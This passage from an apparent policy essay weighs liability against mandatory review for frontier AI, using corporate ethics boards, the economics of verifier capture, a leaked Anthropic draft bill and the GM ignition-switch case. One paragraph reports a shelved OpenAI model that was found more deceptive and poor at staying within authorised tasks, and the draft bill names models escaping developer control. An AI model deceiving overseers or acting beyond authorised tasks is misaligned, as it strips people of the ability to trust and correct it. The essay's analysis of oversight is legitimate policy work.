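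The evidence on safety is much weaker. The same researcher could not remember ever changing a study because of a hired board's suggestion, and said the board's questions were often already answered in the file. This could mean the studies were well designed, or that the boards weren't reading them carefully. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that private investment had pushed some boards to put speed and profit ahead of participants' welfare. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, in *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), blamed private equity for making boards' conflicts of interest worse. Independent boards take precautions, such as keeping sales staff out of meetings and forbidding members to own shares in the company, but some experts told GAO there was little evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions.

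Another solution is to stop the company from choosing its own reviewer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Those auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the real ones were higher. For two years, some factories were instead assigned auditors at random, who were paid from a common fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most, but a regulator could copy all of them for AI.

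Liability therefore looks better when the alternative is review by examiners the developers hire themselves. This argument is much weaker when the examiner is a public agency or a private verifier that the developer did not choose.

### Boards inside companies

Technology companies have often responded to criticism by setting up their own review boards. Facebook announced one in October 2014, after the outcry over its experiment. A panel of senior researchers and staff from its engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams would give extra review to research on particular groups of people or on deeply personal matters such as emotions. The panel's members worked for Facebook and met in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped any bad studies.

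In March 2019 Google appointed eight outsiders to an advisory council on AI, which was supposed to meet four times that year and had no power over any product. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

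Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, but later confirmed that some results came from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. The board approved it afterwards, when refusing could no longer protect the people who had already used the model.

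A board with no legal power can sometimes stop a project by embarrassing the company. In 2022 the ethics board at Axon voted 8–4 against a trial of drones armed with the company's Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones anyway. Nine board members publicly resigned, and the company paused the project within days. The resignations worked because reporters found the story easy to explain, but a dispute over an AI model's test scores might be harder to explain.

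Full legal power doesn't guarantee success either. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board was not trying to block a particular model, but one that was could face a similar revolt, especially if the staff owned shares whose value depended on the release.

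OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the best example of a company stopping itself. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The decision came two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, when another failure would have been very embarrassing. OpenAI also lost less by shelving the model than it might have, because GPT-6.2 Astra was ready by mid-November. A company would find it harder to shelve a model if it had no successor and a competitor was taking its customers.

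Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, by contrast, does not release grant money until a panel has finished reviewing the project. Researchers must explain how their project could harm society and how they would reduce the risk, and the panel can ask for changes. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, report that the panel considered 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the process had influenced the design of their project.

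Stanford needed a separate panel because the Common Rule bars ordinary review boards from considering the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. If Congress extended the Common Rule unchanged to AI companies, reviewers would have to ignore much of the harm to strangers that most worries supporters of review.

| Body | What it could withhold | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's research panel | Internal approval for sensitive studies | Outsiders cannot tell |
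| Google's advisory council | Nothing | Google dissolved it after nine days |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's safety board | Approval under the companies' own rules | Microsoft ran the test first |
| Axon's ethics board | Its members' public support | Axon paused the project after nine members resigned |
| OpenAI's safety staff in 2026 | A pass under the company's own standards | OpenAI shelved the model |
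| Stanford's panel | The release of grant money | Researchers get no money until it finishes |

Stanford's researchers cannot ignore the panel because they need grant money that someone else controls. OpenAI's safety staff had no such power over the company, so their standards applied only because management chose to uphold them. A law could give a reviewer the same control over a company's model release that Stanford's panel has over a grant.

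Liability can also strengthen a company's own board. If the board warns about a fault in writing and the chief executive releases the model anyway, a victim's lawyer could use that warning against the company before a jury. This gives the chief executive a reason to listen to the board, but also a reason to avoid having a board that puts its warnings in writing. On balance, the record of company boards favours a legal requirement for review over trusting companies to review themselves.

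### Excess caution or capture

Fear of blame makes medical review boards cautious, but a company can usually resist such caution much more forcefully than a scientist whose survey has been blocked. Anthropic, for example, got Fable 5 back online in nineteen days.

The same strength can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Suppose a private verifier examines five developers and earns $2 million a year in profit from each. If it refuses a model, that developer leaves, and the verifier loses $10 million over five years. If it approves a model that causes a disaster, it loses its licence and $50 million over the same period. The verifier can therefore expect to make more money by approving the model unless it thinks the chance of a disaster is above 20%.

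The medical board in the earlier example refused anything with more than about a 1% chance of harm. Society's limit for a model that could do very serious damage was also about 1%, so this verifier would be far too lenient. If a regulator assigned verifiers to developers, a verifier would lose nothing by refusing and would again have a reason to be too cautious. Too much caution is probably the better mistake for the most dangerous models, because a developer that loses sales will complain about a wrongful refusal, while the victims of a catastrophe cannot undo it.

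Large companies may also find review easier. Whitney, writing to Astral Codex Ten, describes a friend at a major enterprise that helps develop gene therapies, who doesn't find review boards much of a problem because they accept the enterprise's standard ways of working. Whitney thinks the burden falls on scientists with small budgets or none, whose new methods raise questions the boards have not seen before. The friend's experience may mean that careful companies have little to fear from review, or that the boards have grown too comfortable with companies they review regularly.

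Review can protect large companies from smaller competitors, so large companies might even welcome it. If each review cost a developer $20 million, a company with $5 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.4% of that revenue on one review, while a company with $50 million would spend 40%.

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who prefers existing liability law to new rules, makes a similar accusation against today's frontier developers. He called Amodei's plan for government power over frontier models "regulatory capture" (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*). In September he had argued that companies worried about speed should slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers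 to ensure their tech is safe*).

Sacks is right that a company's support for regulation is weak evidence that the regulation is good. But whether the rules would benefit that company depends on who has to follow them, and the outside assessments in the July FRONTIER Act would apply only to the largest developers, not to start-ups. Consumer and family groups, which have no AI models to sell, have also asked for mandatory audits. And if companies slow down voluntarily, as Sacks advises, each still has to worry that a competitor won't.

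Liability can favour large companies as well. An established developer can pay for insurance and years of litigation, while a single lawsuit might ruin a start-up. Relying on existing liability law, as Sacks suggests, would also suit the industry if victims could rarely win. To compare the two systems fairly, we would need to know how much each would cost the largest developers in practice.

### Anthropic's draft bill

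A recent argument over regulatory capture concerned an AI safety bill that critics thought too weak. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of the bill, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

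The July FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers to define a catastrophic risk, and Anthropic took them from California law. The procedure is more unusual. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators who had tested the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would have to consider how doing so would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

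Private evaluators would examine the models, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out that evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, rather than of noticing the risk. An evaluator that found such a risk in the first week of a two-month assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it.

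The evaluators would also certify themselves, with no licence required and no federal standard to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. GAO found the same risk with Coast, although Coast was subject to FDA rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, notes that the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If the developer had chosen a lenient evaluator, the Commerce Department might never learn enough to go to court.

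Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put some of the company's ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything it wanted. He argued that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, and that courts should be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers. He added that the bar could not be so high that the government never used the power. Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause that would override state law, so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models.

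Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse, since the government had shut off its best models in June without a public explanation. But it could have protected itself in a less risky way. Mowshowitz would let the government suspend a model first, then require the government to defend the decision in court soon afterwards. If the government was wrong, the developer would lose perhaps a week of sales, whereas Anthropic's draft would have the public bear the risk during that week.

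Critics could fairly call the draft an attempt at capture, whatever Anthropic intended, because it would have made review weaker and easier for a developer to manage. But it was not an attempt to escape damages. Cimino said it preserved state common law on liability, and that the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion did not excuse a developer from paying for smaller harms. Victims could still have sued for money, but Hashim reports that the draft would have stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

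### Money, lawyers and secrets

The threat of damages should work better on a company than on an individual scientist, as long as the company can pay for the harm and victims can find out what happened. A large developer can usually pay for ordinary harms, while an individual scientist usually cannot. The developer also has managers who can compare the cost of a precaution with the damages it would prevent, and insurers that may question its precautions before renewing a policy. A scientist running an unfunded study can only avoid the risk by giving up the study.

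A company can keep victims from learning that its product harmed them. General Motors sold millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. In 2006 one of its engineers approved a better switch without changing the part number, so the old and new parts looked the same in the records. Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in one of the older cars in 2010. An engineer working for her family's lawyer took several switches apart and discovered the change.

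GM settled with the family confidentially in September 2013 and did not begin to recall the cars until February 2014. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The lawsuit succeeded where the government had failed, since federal safety officials had twice considered investigating and decided against it. But it came years after GM's engineers knew something was wrong, and an official with a right to see its engineering records might have noticed the redesigned switch much sooner.

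A confidential settlement can benefit the developer and the people it pays while harming everyone else. Suppose a fault in a medical app injures 100 people, each with a claim worth $3 million, but only ten know that the app was to blame. The developer could pay those ten $5 million each to keep quiet. They would get more than a court would give them, the developer would pay $50 million instead of $300 million, and the other 90 would get nothing. If fixing the fault cost $100 million, the developer might not fix it, though it would have done so if all 100 people had been able to sue.

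Legislators can limit secrecy without creating a reviewer. Florida has banned agreements and court orders that conceal a public hazard since 1990, though a court still has to learn that the hazard exists. A duty to report serious incidents to the government works earlier, because it does not depend on a victim suspecting anything. Secrecy is therefore a reason to prefer review, if the reviewer can see the company's records and not just what the company chooses to show.

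Companies can also lobby to limit their liability. In the late 1990s American cities began suing gun makers over shootings, partly to force them to be more careful about who sold their guns. The industry and its supporters lobbied Congress, which in 2005 barred most lawsuits against the industry over the criminal misuse of guns. AI developers could seek similar protection from misuse claims without accepting the audits that Ball's proposal would require in return.

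A reviewer may be even easier to weaken. Congress can cut an agency's budget with one line in a spending bill, and few voters would notice if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation lost half of its $15 million. To end liability for AI, Congress would have to override the law of fifty states, and victims' families and their lawyers would argue against it in public.
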